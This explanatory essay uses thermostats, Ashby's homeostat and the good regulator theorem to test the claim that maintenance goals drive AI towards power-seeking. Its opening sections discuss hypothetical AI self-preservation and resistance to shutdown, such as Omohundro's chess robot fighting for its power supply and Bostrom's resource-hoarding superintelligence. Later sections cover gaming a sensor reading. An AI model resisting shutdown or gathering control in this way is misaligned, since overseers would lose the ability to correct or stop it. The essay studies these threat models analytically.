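# Thermostats, homeostats and feedback regulators: keeping a condition true without dangerous agency

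## The argument that upkeep leads to power-seeking, and the thermostat as a counterexample

A thermostat holds the temperature of a room near a chosen value. It measures the temperature, compares the reading with the value on its dial (the set point), and turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. It is a feedback regulator, a device that holds a variable near a target by acting on the error, the gap between the target and the reading. The float valve in a cistern and the governor on a steam engine are also regulators. In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built another, the homeostat, which changes its own wiring at random until its variables stay within limits.

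Some people argue that giving an AI the goal of keeping something true indefinitely is dangerous in itself, because any system with such a goal always has a reason to protect itself and gather resources. The thermostat looks like a clear counterexample. It can regulate temperature for decades without making plans or trying to take control of its power supply. Whether it is a counterexample depends on what we mean when we say that a system has a goal of that kind.

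### Goals that end and goals that do not

An achievement goal, such as boiling a pan of water, is to bring about a condition once. The work is finished when the water boils. A maintenance goal, such as keeping a room at 20 °C, is to keep a condition true over time. This work is never finished, because the room can still go cold however long it has been warm.

The argument that upkeep is dangerous rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals (goals an agent pursues for their own sake) give reason for the same means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Someone who wants to endow a hospital and someone who wants to win a war can both use money, and both have reason to stay alive for now. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep control over resources or people because that control serves some further goal. If control helps achieve nearly any goal,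 nearly every agent has some reason to seek it.

The best-known statement of the thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. He lists several means of this kind, and two of them matter for upkeep. One is self-preservation. Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can often act later to make success more likely if it still exists, so it has a reason now to ensure its survival, even if it places no value on survival itself.

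Bostrom's case for resource acquisition includes an example very close to a maintenance goal, although he does not use the term. Suppose a superintelligence's goals concern only what happens inside one small volume of space, such as its home planet. Bostrom argues that it would still have reason to harvest matter and energy from far outside that volume, because it could use the surplus to build ever stronger defences around it. If gathering resources keeps getting easier, this could go on indefinitely, even though each new layer of defence adds less than the last. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, a now archived online reference work on AI alignment, gives a simpler example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed.

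### The argument in steps

Laid out for maintenance goals in general, the argument runs like this:

1. The condition must hold indefinitely, so no date arrives after which the system can stop.
2. Threats to the condition never end.
3. Shutdown is such a threat, and so is a shortage of energy, spare parts or whatever else the work uses up, because a system that is off or starved cannot correct the next disturbance.
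4. So the system has reason to prevent both. If people control the switch or the supplies, it has reason to gain some control over those people.

Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that something breaks the condition for good. The chance that the condition survives *n* years is then 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 37 per cent for a century and about 0.004 per cent for a millennium. As long as the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however low, the chance of lasting forever is zero. An agent that took "indefinitely" literally would therefore have to keep lowering the yearly risk forever.

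The argument's premises are all true of a thermostat. Its job is to hold a house at 20 °C for as long as anyone lives there. Cold nights and open windows keep disturbing the temperature, and the room cools if the thermostat loses power. Yet the thermostat does nothing to guard its power supply. A defender of the argument could reply that the conclusion is only about reasons. In a thin sense, the temperature of the room does give a reason to padlock the fuse box. But that reason cannot affect the thermostat's behaviour, and the supposed danger was in the behaviour.

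The four steps rely on an unstated premise, that the system picks its actions by their predicted effect on the condition. Arbital's entry on consequentialism, which here means a way of choosing actions rather than the moral theory, divides this premise into four parts. The agent must be able to forecast the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions whose forecasts rank high, and carry those actions out. We assume all of this whenever we infer that an agent will do something because it would serve its goal. The entry attributes resistance to shutdown to this ability, combined with some understanding of the relevant part of the world.

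The extra premise also explains why the argument doesn't require anyone to build a survival instinct into a system. *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with air travel. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they want to be somewhere else and can work out what that takes, not because they have an independent drive to buy tickets. Similarly, an agent that can trace the consequences of its own shutdown doesn't need a separate fear of shutdown to avoid it. A thermostat compares the present temperature with the set point, but it doesn't trace consequences or compare possible futures.

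### Whom the thesis covers

The standard statements of instrumental convergence are worded more narrowly than a claim about every system with a goal, though some only slightly. The thermostat would refute a claim that broad.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, claims that certain drives will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The words "sufficiently advanced" exclude a thermostat. In a conference talk on the paper, posted in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he makes the claim about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", including every system his fellow speakers had discussed at the meeting. His example is a chess robot. He argues that the robot will try to prevent being turned off, because it could then play no more chess, which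 is a very bad outcome by its own values.

Omohundro's talk loosely defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Read generously, this includes a thermostat, because turning on the heating is the more likely of its two possible actions to warm a cold room. But elsewhere in the talk he supplies the missing premise, saying that a system will see the need to make its goals clear to its future versions if it has "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". He states this condition for goal protection and does not repeat it for self-protection, but the chess robot needs this ability just as much. Without it, the robot could not predict that someone reaching for the plug would lead to fewer games of chess.

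Bostrom's restriction is firmer because he defines his terms. His informal statement of the thesis concerns "almost any intelligent agent", while the official formulation a few lines later has the weaker "many intelligent agents". His book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted in an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), widens the phrase again to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". Every version is about intelligent agents, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A thermostat has none of these skills, so the thesis does not apply to it. He adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, so he deals mainly with a hypothetical superintelligence. He also allows that an agent without the technology to gather resources easily may often find that more of them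 are not worth the effort.

None of these works defends the unrestricted claim that anything with a maintenance goal will seek power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares keep Omohundro's restriction to sufficiently advanced systems when they restate his view in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The dispute over formal versions of the thesis is also about agents that make decisions in pursuit of goals. Thorstad takes the sceptical side in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, while *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis. Even in informal debate, people soon give up the broad version. The online essay *Against Instrumental Convergence* attacks the thesis on the ground that most possible minds do not have goals in the required sense, and a participant in the discussion beneath it concedes that the thesis mostly applies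 to the AI systems people have to worry about, not to all possible minds. The unrestricted claim seems to arise when people shorten the argument and drop the premise about prediction.

### Two senses of having a maintenance goal

That premise is easy to drop because "has a maintenance goal" can mean two things. It can mean that the device's operation keeps the condition true (upkeep by mechanism) or that the device searches for whatever keeps the condition true (upkeep by search). *Against Instrumental Convergence* draws nearly the same distinction in the discussion, between a system that merely performs some task and one that has performing it as a goal.

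A thermostat and a caretaker can both have the job of keeping a room at 20 °C, but they respond differently to a fault that the thermostat's designer did not provide for. Suppose the boiler breaks down in January. The thermostat closes its contact, which stays closed while the room cools to 5 °C. The caretaker brings in a fan heater, rings an engineer, and perhaps tapes a note to the fuse box asking people not to touch it. Only the caretaker looks for ways to keep the room warm, and the note is a first, very mild step towards controlling who can switch off the power.

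Upkeep by mechanism therefore does not in itself lead to power-seeking, and one harmless thermostat is enough to refute the general claim that all upkeep does. The thermostat is not evidence either way about upkeep by search, because it doesn't search. Anyone who cites the thermostat against Bostrom has changed the meaning of "goal", and so has anyone who infers "this system will resist shutdown" directly from "this system's job is to keep something true".

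However, foresight can shape a mechanism that has none of its own. Arbital describes an air conditioner as an artefact that its engineers selected, out of all the things they could have built, because they predicted that running it would produce cold air. If they also foresaw power cuts, they may have given the thermostat a backup battery, and then the device does protect its own operation in a small way, although it forecasts nothing. Natural selection can produce similar self-protection without any engineer. Arbital calls such cases pseudoconsequentialist, meaning that the process or its product behaves somewhat as if it chose actions for their results, with no explicit forecast anywhere. According to the entry, this may be enough for convergent strategies to appear.

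A mechanism is not harmless by definition, because its designer or its history may have given it self-protective parts, but it does not invent new ones. *Against Instrumental Convergence* applies this to machine learning, arguing that training will produce a system that resists shutdown if it includes episodes in which the system loses reward by being shut down, and that resistance is unlikely without such episodes. A critic in the same discussion answers that nobody can be sure the training included none. That is a fair worry about a system that has learned from millions of episodes, but a very small one about a thermostat's metal strip, which bends when it warms up.

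### What could make the difference

The thermostat is harmless even though its goal is endless, but an agent whose goal has an end can still be dangerous. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* takes an example from the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom fills a cauldron and keeps going until the workshop floods. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise, which is a textbook achievement goal. But it maximises its *expected* score, which equals the probability that the cauldron is full enough by then, and that probability never quite reaches 1 because the broom's cameras might be faulty or its memory corrupt. Another bucket always raises the probability by some tiny amount, so the broom keeps fetching water. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent whose goal is to produce just 32 paperclips. It could go on checking its count forever,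 and gathering resources for further checks, if doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

Whether a system has an achievement goal or a maintenance goal therefore does not determine whether it is safe, but the distinction still matters for agents that search. Arbital's remedy for the broom is a threshold that lets it accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent probability of filling the cauldron, and then do no more. This gives an achievement goal a natural stopping point, although the threshold does not rule out plans that flood the workshop. The same threshold is much harder to meet for upkeep. A 95 per cent chance of maintaining a condition for a thousand years requires a yearly risk of about one in 20,000, and over unlimited time no constant risk above zero is low enough. The solution is to give the goal an end date or replace it with a rule about the present moment. A thermostat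 already follows the second kind of rule, which covers only what to do at the current temperature.

The thermostat differs from Bostrom's planet-guarding superintelligence in at least three ways, any of which might be what makes upkeep dangerous. The first is lookahead, which means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences. The second is an open-ended set of threats. A system's threat model is the set of things it treats as able to break the condition it maintains, and a planner whose threat model contains only cold weather has no reason to resist shutdown. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* puts the threshold at the point where an agent understands that it is an AI running on a computer and that it can't act once the computer is off. The third is an open-ended set of actions, which extends beyond switching a boiler on and off.

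The disagreement over chess shows that a machine can have lookahead without open-ended threats and open-ended actions. Omohundro's chess robot fights for its power supply. *Against Instrumental Convergence* replies that a program can search for winning lines while considering only chess moves, so "resist being turned off" is not among the options it compares. These descriptions could both be correct, of different machines that look ahead but differ in what they can represent and do. A thermostat lacks all three ingredients, so we cannot learn from its good behaviour which of them matters. We can find out by starting with the bare device and adding each ingredient in turn.

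## How thermostats and homeostats hold a condition

A thermostat works through a loop with four parts: a sensor, a comparison, an actuator and the room. In an old mechanical thermostat, the sensor is a metal strip that bends with temperature. The dial sets how far the strip must bend to touch an electrical contact, so the strip and the dial together compare the temperature with the set point. When the strip touches the contact, it switches on the boiler, which is the actuator, the part that changes the temperature. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the contact opens, switching the boiler off.

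The strip and the temperature therefore affect each other. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback in the book *The Things We Do*, explains this loop with a toilet cistern. The float falls with the water and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. Because the valve responds to the water level, the cistern refills to the same line even if you press the lever lightly and only part of the water escapes.

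A thermostat needs no separate arrangements for cold nights, open windows and draughty doors, because they all change the temperature at the strip. Engineers call these disturbances, meaning influences that push the temperature away from its target. The thermostat can correct for a disturbance its designer never thought of, provided that the strip senses it and the boiler is strong enough to counter it.

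### One room, worked through

Suppose a room has a 5 kW heater. The room loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and warming it by one degree takes 3.6 megajoules of heat. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room falls to 19.5 °C and off when it reaches 20.5 °C. Between those temperatures, a range called the dead band, it leaves the heater as it is. Without the dead band, the thermostat would rapidly switch the heater on and off around 20 °C.

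When it is 0 °C outside, a room at 20 °C loses 4 kW. With the heater on, 1 kW is left over to warm the room, which comes to 3.6 megajoules an hour, or one degree an hour. With the heater off, the room cools at four degrees an hour. The temperature takes about an hour to rise through the dead band and about 15 minutes to fall back, so the heater runs for 60 minutes out of every 75, or 80 per cent of the time.

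The same arithmetic gives the room's behaviour in other weather:

| Outside | Heat loss at 20 °C | Change with heater on | Change with heater off | Heater runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 2 kW | +3 degrees an hour | −2 degrees an hour | 40% of the time | cycles between 19.5 and 20.5 °C |
| 0 °C | 4 kW | +1 degree an hour | −4 degrees an hour | 80% of the time | cycles between 19.5 and 20.5 °C |
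| −5 °C | 5 kW | none | −5 degrees an hour | all the time | stays at 20 °C |
| −10 °C | 6 kW | −1 degree an hour at first | −6 degrees an hour | all the time | sinks to 15 °C |

On the coldest day the heater saturates, meaning it is already running at its limit and cannot correct any further. The room keeps cooling until it loses only 5 kW, which happens at 15 °C, 25 degrees warmer than the outside air. The thermostat's contact stays closed throughout, just as it would if the boiler had broken down, and it stays closed whether the room is one degree too cold or five.

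The only protection against saturation is a big enough heater. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a control engineering textbook, gives the rule that a furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day. The installer, not the thermostat, has to forecast that day's weather before choosing the furnace.

### Proportional and integral control

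An on/off thermostat applies either full heat or none, so the temperature keeps rising and falling. A proportional controller avoids this by making the heater's output proportional to the error. Suppose it supplies 5 kW for each degree the room is below the setpoint, up to the heater's limit. When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at about 19.2 °C, which is 0.77 degrees below the setpoint. At that temperature the heater supplies about 3.85 kW, the same amount of heat the room loses.

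The room can't settle at exactly 20 °C, because with no error there would be no heat. The shortfall varies with the weather, and shrinks to about 0.4 degrees when it is 10 °C outside. In the textbook's example of cruise control, the car also settles slightly below its target speed. Each degree of throttle changes the car's speed by 10 mph, and a 1 per cent slope slows it by 5 mph. A controller that sets the throttle from the desired speed alone, without measuring the actual speed, loses the full 5 mph on the slope. A proportional controller that opens the throttle by ten degrees for each mph of error loses only about 0.05 mph on the slope, but on a level road the car does about 64.4 mph instead of the 65 mph the driver set.

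Making the controller respond more strongly to each degree of error reduces the shortfall, but only up to a point. Heat takes time to spread and sensors take time to warm up, so the controller reacts late, and a very strong response tends to push the temperature past the target. Similarly, a public-address system starts to squeal when someone turns the amplifier up too far and sound from the loudspeakers goes back into the microphone.

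Integral control removes the shortfall. The controller keeps a running total of the error and makes the heater's output proportional to that total. While the room is too cold, the total grows and the heat increases. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at exactly 20 °C, with the total at the value that produces the 4 kW the room needs. If the outside temperature falls to −2 °C, the room cools slightly and the total grows until the output settles at 4.4 kW.

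The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but its stored total comes to follow the weather, so one can argue that it contains a very small model of the weather. Most industrial controllers combine proportional and integral terms. Some add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. This amounts to extending the current trend a short way ahead in a straight line, which is a kind of prediction, but the controller doesn't compare what would happen under different actions.

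None of these refinements would warm the room on the −10 °C day. A controller with an integral term would raise its demand past the 6 kW that the room needs, but the heater would still supply only 5 kW. The controller's running total of the error would keep growing, a fault that engineers call integral windup.

### What "indefinitely" means for a thermostat

A thermostat can hold a room at 20 °C for decades, but only if the weather stays within the heater's capacity and someone keeps the system running. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that lets us state these conditions exactly.

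They treat the device and its environment as a single system that moves forward in steps. Each state of this system is a pair, consisting of the state of the device and the state of the environment, and a fixed rule determines which pair comes next. An observer then chooses the good set, which contains every pair in which the condition holds. In their own thermostat example, these are the pairs in which the temperature is between 19 and 25 °C. The device counts as a good regulator if there is a set of pairs, called a regulating set, with these properties:

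- The set contains at least one pair.
- From any pair in the set, the next step leads to another pair in the set.
- Every pair in the set is also in the good set.

If the system starts inside a regulating set it can never leave, so the condition holds at every later step.

The worked room has such a set. Suppose the good set runs from 19 to 21 °C, the thermostat reads the temperature once a minute, and the outside air stays at 0 °C. One regulating set contains every pair with the heater on and the room at least 19.4 °C but below 20.5 °C, and every pair with the heater off and the room above 19.5 °C but no warmer than 20.6 °C. A minute of heating adds less than 0.02 degrees and a minute of cooling removes about 0.07, so the temperature can overshoot a switching point only slightly before the next reading, and the system stays in the set.

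The definition uses pairs because the temperature alone does not determine what happens next. If the room is at 20.99 °C with the heater off, it cools and stays within the good set. If the heater is on at the same temperature, the room passes 21 °C within a minute, before the next reading can turn the heater off. The second pair is in the good set but not in any regulating set. Virgo and colleagues stress this dependence on the starting state, which means that a device can be a good regulator by their definition and still fail if it starts in the wrong one.

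In changing weather, the state of the environment has to include the outside temperature. The room then has a regulating set if the outside temperature always stays between −6 °C and 21 °C. At −6 °C, full heat can just hold the room at 19 °C, and above 21 °C the room would overheat with the heater off. During a long night at −10 °C, the room would fall below 19 °C in less than two hours, so no state that leads to even one such night, even ten years later, can belong to a regulating set.

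The definition covers only deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend their results to systems that involve chance. If every winter brought a fixed probability, even 1 per cent, of a night too cold for the heater, the room would almost certainly get too cold eventually. So "indefinitely" has to mean "for as long as the disturbances stay within certain bounds".

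Besides cold, those disturbances include a worn contact, a boiler due for servicing and an unpaid gas bill. If a real house has a regulating set, it is because the rule for the environment includes people who deal with these problems. The definition is nearly symmetrical between device and environment, and Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that calling the device the regulator is the observer's choice. In a cellar that stays at 20 °C on its own, even a thermostat with a broken contact would count as a good regulator.

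A thermostat depends on power and spare parts, so the argument that upkeep leads to power-seeking is correct on that point. But the people who live in the house, rather than the thermostat, plan ahead and secure them.

### The reading and the room

A thermostat holds the temperature of its sensor near the set point. If the set point is 20 °C, the room stays near 20 °C only if the sensor and the room are at about the same temperature. If a lamp keeps the sensor three degrees warmer than the room, the room will hover around 17 °C while the reading hovers around 20 °C, and nothing in the loop will register a fault.

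*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* gives an example from one author's home. When he renovated his kitchen, the new ovens went against a wall with the thermostat on the other side. Now, when dinner is in the oven on a cold day, his study gets cold unless someone resets the thermostat.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, generalizes this to the principle that control systems control what they sense, varying their output as much as needed to keep the input steady. In the room example, the heater runs for 40 per cent of the time on a mild day and 80 per cent on a cold one. Powers concludes that, to be useful to its owner, a control system needs an input that depends only on what the owner wants to control. The person who chooses where to put the thermostat therefore helps determine whether the room stays warm.

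The textbook also includes a story about a new worker in a nitroglycerin factory who controlled the temperature of the process by hand. His instructions were to keep the reading below 300 degrees. On an inspection tour, his supervisor noticed that the batch was dangerously hot and found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap to bring the reading down. They got out just before the explosion. The textbook's moral is that automatic control is sometimes better than manual control.

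An ordinary thermostat would have been better here because it has fewer ways to change its reading. The worker could cool either the batch or the thermometer. A thermostat can only operate the boiler, and the boiler can warm the strip only by warming the air around it, so holding the reading steady usually keeps the room at the set temperature. A regulator with more ways to affect its own sensor would lack this safeguard.

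### A machine that rewires itself

If an electrician reverses one connection in a thermostat, so that heat comes on when the room is too warm, the loop drives the temperature away from the set point. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a thermostat set to 37 °C after a disturbance has pushed the temperature to 40 °C. If the thermostat works properly, the temperature will then stay within limits we can name, such as 36 and 40 °C. If one component is the wrong way round, we can't name any limit without other facts, such as the melting point of the solder.

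Checking a loop's parts one at a time doesn't show whether the loop is stable. Ashby lists six links in a gas thermostat, from the effect of temperature on a capsule that swells or shrinks to the effect of the flame on the capsule's temperature. Reversing any one link makes a stable loop run away, and reversing a second makes it stable again. He estimates that a thermostat assembled at random would have an even chance of being stable, and the chance falls as the number of variables grows.

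Ashby wanted to know how a brain could get such connections right without a designer to check them. His standard example was a kitten that at first may walk almost into a fire, but later learns to sit at a comfortable distance. He proposed what he called an ultrastable system, in which certain variables must stay within limits. The wiring stays the same as long as they do, and changes when one of them passes a critical value. The system needs no way to identify good wiring, because it discards any wiring that leads to a critical value and keeps the first that doesn't.

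The homeostat, a working example, had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. It was built to keep each magnet's angle from its central position within limits. Each unit sent a current proportional to its magnet's angle to the other three units, where it passed through a coil and pushed on their magnets. Each connection had one control for the direction of the push and another for its strength.

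For some settings of these controls, the four magnets moved to the centre and returned there whenever someone pushed them away. For other settings, they swung outwards faster and faster. An operator could choose the settings by hand, but Ashby also gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, each of which put a different set of values into the circuit. The four switches together had 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung to about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and its unit's switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back.

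The randomness was in the values, which came from a published table of random numbers. The switches moved through their positions in order, and the complete machine was deterministic. Its behaviour would have seemed to change spontaneously to an observer who could see only the magnets, but by watching the switches as well, the observer could in principle have predicted every move.

### Reversed connections and a glass fibre

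In the simplest of Ashby's trials, a single unit acted on itself through its stepping switch. The push on the magnet was proportional to the magnet's angle multiplied by a number that depended on the switch's position. The current pushed the magnet back towards the centre if that number was negative, and further out if it was positive.

The unit was stable at first, so the magnet returned when the operator displaced it. The operator then reversed the connection between the unit's output and its input. The magnet swung away until it passed the critical angle and set off the switch. The switch's next position happened to make the unit stable again. After a second reversal, three switch positions failed before a fourth restored stability.

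With two units, an observer could see how the machine compensated for a reversed connection. The operator controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and a stepping switch controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first, moving the second magnet up moved the first one up. After the operator reversed the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 and the machine settled, the same movement sent the first magnet down. The switch had reversed the connection from unit 2 to unit 1, which cancelled out the operator's reversal.

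A designer might well expect these faults, so Ashby also tested the machine with complications that nobody had thought of until after it was built. In one trial, with three units running, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a combination that was stable with the fibre in place. That stability depended on the fibre, and when the operator gently lifted it away, the system became unstable again.

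In another trial, the operator reversed one connection from time to time. The first setting was stable with the connection one way round but not the other, so the machine soon lost it. The next setting happened to be stable both ways, and after that the reversals no longer set off the switch. Ashby also acted as a trainer. He pushed the first magnet, and whenever the second moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing the third to an extreme position. After two punishments, the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it continued to do so in the later tests.

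The homeostat therefore falls between the thermostat and the caretaker with the fan heater. Like the caretaker, it could recover from a fault its designer had not provided for. But it did so without forecasting anything, and it was limited to the 390,625 settings of its switches. None of those settings gave it control over its own mains supply.

Ashby explained the practical difference with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If an ordinary autopilot's connections to the ailerons are reversed, it responds to a small roll by increasing it, and keeps increasing it. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll became large enough, its switches would start to move, and the first suitable setting would bring the plane level. He concluded that an ultrastable pilot "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random". "Safely" is a strong word for this thought experiment. The homeostat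 tries one setting every two or three seconds, so four bad settings in a row would mean about ten seconds of flight with the wrong wiring, and whether the aeroplane survived would depend on its altitude.

### The price of blind search

The autopilot example depends on errors being survivable, as Ashby says later in the book. The system must reach its critical values well before the fatal ones, or it will be destroyed before it changes its wiring. He notes that an animal usually spits out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but has no defence against a poison without taste or smell. He also describes a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. On several occasions her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning unconcernedly against a hot stove. The burns set off no signal that would have made her behave differently.

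Even well-placed limits don't help in an environment that changes suddenly. Ashby imagines connecting the homeostat to a powerful spring that drags the magnets away from the centre whenever the machine passes through a particular state. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state, because nothing goes wrong until the spring is released. Any system that learns only by going wrong has to release the spring before it can learn to avoid it, and if the spring is strong enough, the system won't get a second trial. Predicting the spring's effect would give a system a chance of avoiding it.

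The length of each trial also matters. If the switch moves too soon, it discards good settings before they can bring the magnets back, and if it waits too long, a bad setting has time to do serious damage. The homeostat's interval of two or three seconds suited its magnets, but another machine would need a different interval, which somebody would have to choose.

The most serious problem is the time the search takes. Holding each of the 390,625 combinations for two or three seconds would take between nine and fourteen days. In practice the machine recovered quickly because stable settings were fairly common. Ashby calculates how long the search takes when they are rarer. Suppose that a random setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any one environment, and that finding a stable setting for one environment takes a second on average. If the same setting has to work in *N* different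 environments, and the chances are independent, the average time is 10^(*N* − 1) seconds. That is 100 seconds for three environments and about 320 billion years for twenty.

The homeostat doesn't build on what it has already found, either. When it adapts to a second environment, it usually loses the setting that worked in the first, and has to start again from nothing if it returns there. Ashby notes that children are different, because learning two times three doesn't make them forget two times two. The homeostat also makes no gradual progress. In the trial that needed four settings, the first three brought it no closer to success.

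He considered a homeostat enlarged to a hundred units and concluded that it would have practically no chance of finding a stable setting. This makes an earlier claim in the same book, that an ultrastable system with a thousand variables needs only about six things specified in advance, much less appealing. The short specification guarantees that the system will keep a stable setting once it finds one, but not that it will find one in any reasonable time.

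Ashby's remedy was to drop the assumption that every part affects every other part. If a large system consists of many small ones that are largely independent, each can search on its own and keep what it finds while the others continue searching. Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, found a similar pattern when he simulated a robot controlled by a homeostat. Adding units to the homeostat made it slower to reach equilibrium, which he connects with Ashby's law of requisite variety, and removing connections between the units made it faster.

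### A homeostat on wheels

The idea of a mobile homeostat comes from *Design for a Brain*. Ashby suggested that an ultrastable machine that could move would seek bright places if its critical values were set so that dim light made it change its wiring. Someone could change what it sought without touching the rest of the machine. With a red filter over its sensor, for example, it would seek red places and avoid green ones.

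More than sixty years later, *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) described a physical robot of this kind. It had two motors, one for each side, and four light sensors around its body. Each motor had its own homeostat unit. The two units were not directly connected, so one could affect the other only by moving the robot and changing what the sensors received. Every three seconds, the robot checked that the light was above a minimum level and that the motors were within their limits. If not, it chose new connection strengths at random. Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted for 20 checks, or one minute.

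The robot found many stable settings, and in many of them it simply spun on the spot. Battle calls these solutions degenerate and points out that staying still is often the easiest way to keep the illumination constant. The robot had fully met its condition, which covered only the light reading, but its designer had hoped for something more like goal-seeking. The mismatch is milder than the one in the nitroglycerin factory, since the robot really was in the light, but in both cases someone had specified a reading and wanted something more.

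In one setting that Battle examines in detail, the robot circled the lamp about once every 6.7 seconds, always driving backwards, and the light reading never fell below the minimum. No one had programmed the robot to orbit or to reverse. This is good evidence that blind switching can find an unplanned way to hold a condition in a real, if very simple, environment. It is weaker evidence of how reliably blind switching can do so, because Battle does not say how often the robot found an orbit or how long the searches took, and a minute is a short test of behaviour that is supposed to last.

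Battle himself also designed two routines to help the robot recover when a setting failed. When the robot strayed too far from the lamp, one routine took it back to a fixed distance and turned it to a fixed angle before it tried another random setting. When it ran into the lamp, the other made it reverse for a second and then choose a new setting.

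## Whether a regulator needs a model of its world

The thermostat looked harmless because it doesn't predict what its actions will do. A famous theorem by Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant seems to contradict this. Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claims to prove the statement in its title and concludes that anyone who builds a successful regulator also builds a model, knowingly or not. If so, a working thermostat contains a model of the house and is closer to a planner than it looks.

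Whether a regulator needs a model depends largely on what "model" means. Planning requires a world model, an internal representation that can be used to predict how actions will affect the environment. Conant and Ashby use "model" in a much weaker sense.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In the theorem, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together produce an outcome. Each state has a fixed probability, and the regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by the entropy, −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

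Suppose it is always either 10 °C or 0 °C outside the room from the previous section. A regulator that supplies 2 kW on mild days and 4 kW on cold days keeps the room at 20 °C every day, so the entropy is zero.

The proof begins with a regulator that makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose that on cold days it sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Moving some probability from one of these actions to the other would make the outcomes more unequal in probability, which would lower the entropy. But the entropy can't go any lower, so all the actions the regulator might take on a cold day must have the same outcome. It can therefore keep one of them and drop the others without changing the outcome. Doing this for every state leaves a regulator that takes exactly one action in each state. Conant and Ashby call this a model because the regulator's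 actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

This doesn't cover every good regulator. Suppose the room has two 4 kW heaters, one gas and one electric, and the regulator tosses a coin on cold days to choose between them. The room is still at 20 °C every day, and no regulator could do better, but the weather no longer determines the regulator's action. Conant and Ashby concede this after the proof, writing that the optimal regulators which are not models "are all unnecessarily complex". Their proof therefore applies only to the simplest of the best regulators, although their title refers to all good ones. Virgo and colleagues point out this gap and credit earlier blog posts by the mathematician John Baez and the researcher John Wentworth. Baez got stuck reading the paper and worked out his own version of what the theorem should be.

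Even the simplest optimal regulator need not contain a model in the usual sense. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains that such a regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the values of the system's variables and then acts on them. But it need not work out those values internally. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, illustrates this with a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator is a putter fixed at an arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. Its angle is a function of the hole's position, because a constant is a function of anything, but the putter isn't a model of that position in the usual sense.

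The entropy criterion also does not depend on the set point. If the regulator supplied no heat on mild days and 2 kW on cold ones, the room would be at 10 °C every day, and the entropy would again be zero. The same commenter imagines a regulator that minimises entropy by letting the streets fill up with rubbish, since that outcome is easy to guarantee. Another participant replies that a "good regulator" in this paper is one that keeps things regular, whether or not the result is good. That is a fair reading of the paper, which states its criterion openly.

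Conant and Ashby rank thermostats low. They distinguish regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause. When ice-cold air blows past a cow, its blood warms without cooling first, because nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body reacts. A thermostat reacts only after the room has cooled. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since some variation in the outcome always remains. They apply the theorem to both kinds, but only to regulators with the least possible variation, and a thermostat that lets the room drift between 19.5 and 20.5 °C is not one of those. The room's temperature also doesn't determine what the thermostat does, since at 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which switching point the room passed last.

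*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a page on the forum LessWrong, uses a thermostat as its archetypal example. But unlike most household thermostats, that one measures the random fluctuations in the temperature outside.

### Two repairs

Wentworth's own version of the theorem requires more of the regulator. According to a summary beneath his post, the regulator first receives some data and must store whatever it will need later. It then receives a second input, which in effect determines the game it has to play, and it can use only that input and what it stored. If the games are varied enough that any difference in the system would change the best move in at least one of them, an optimal regulator that stores nothing superfluous must have stored exactly what the data reveal about the system.

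This is a much better reason to speak of a model, because the regulator has to store information for tasks it hasn't yet been given. A thermostat never has to do this, because it acts on each reading as it comes and stores only whether the heater is on.

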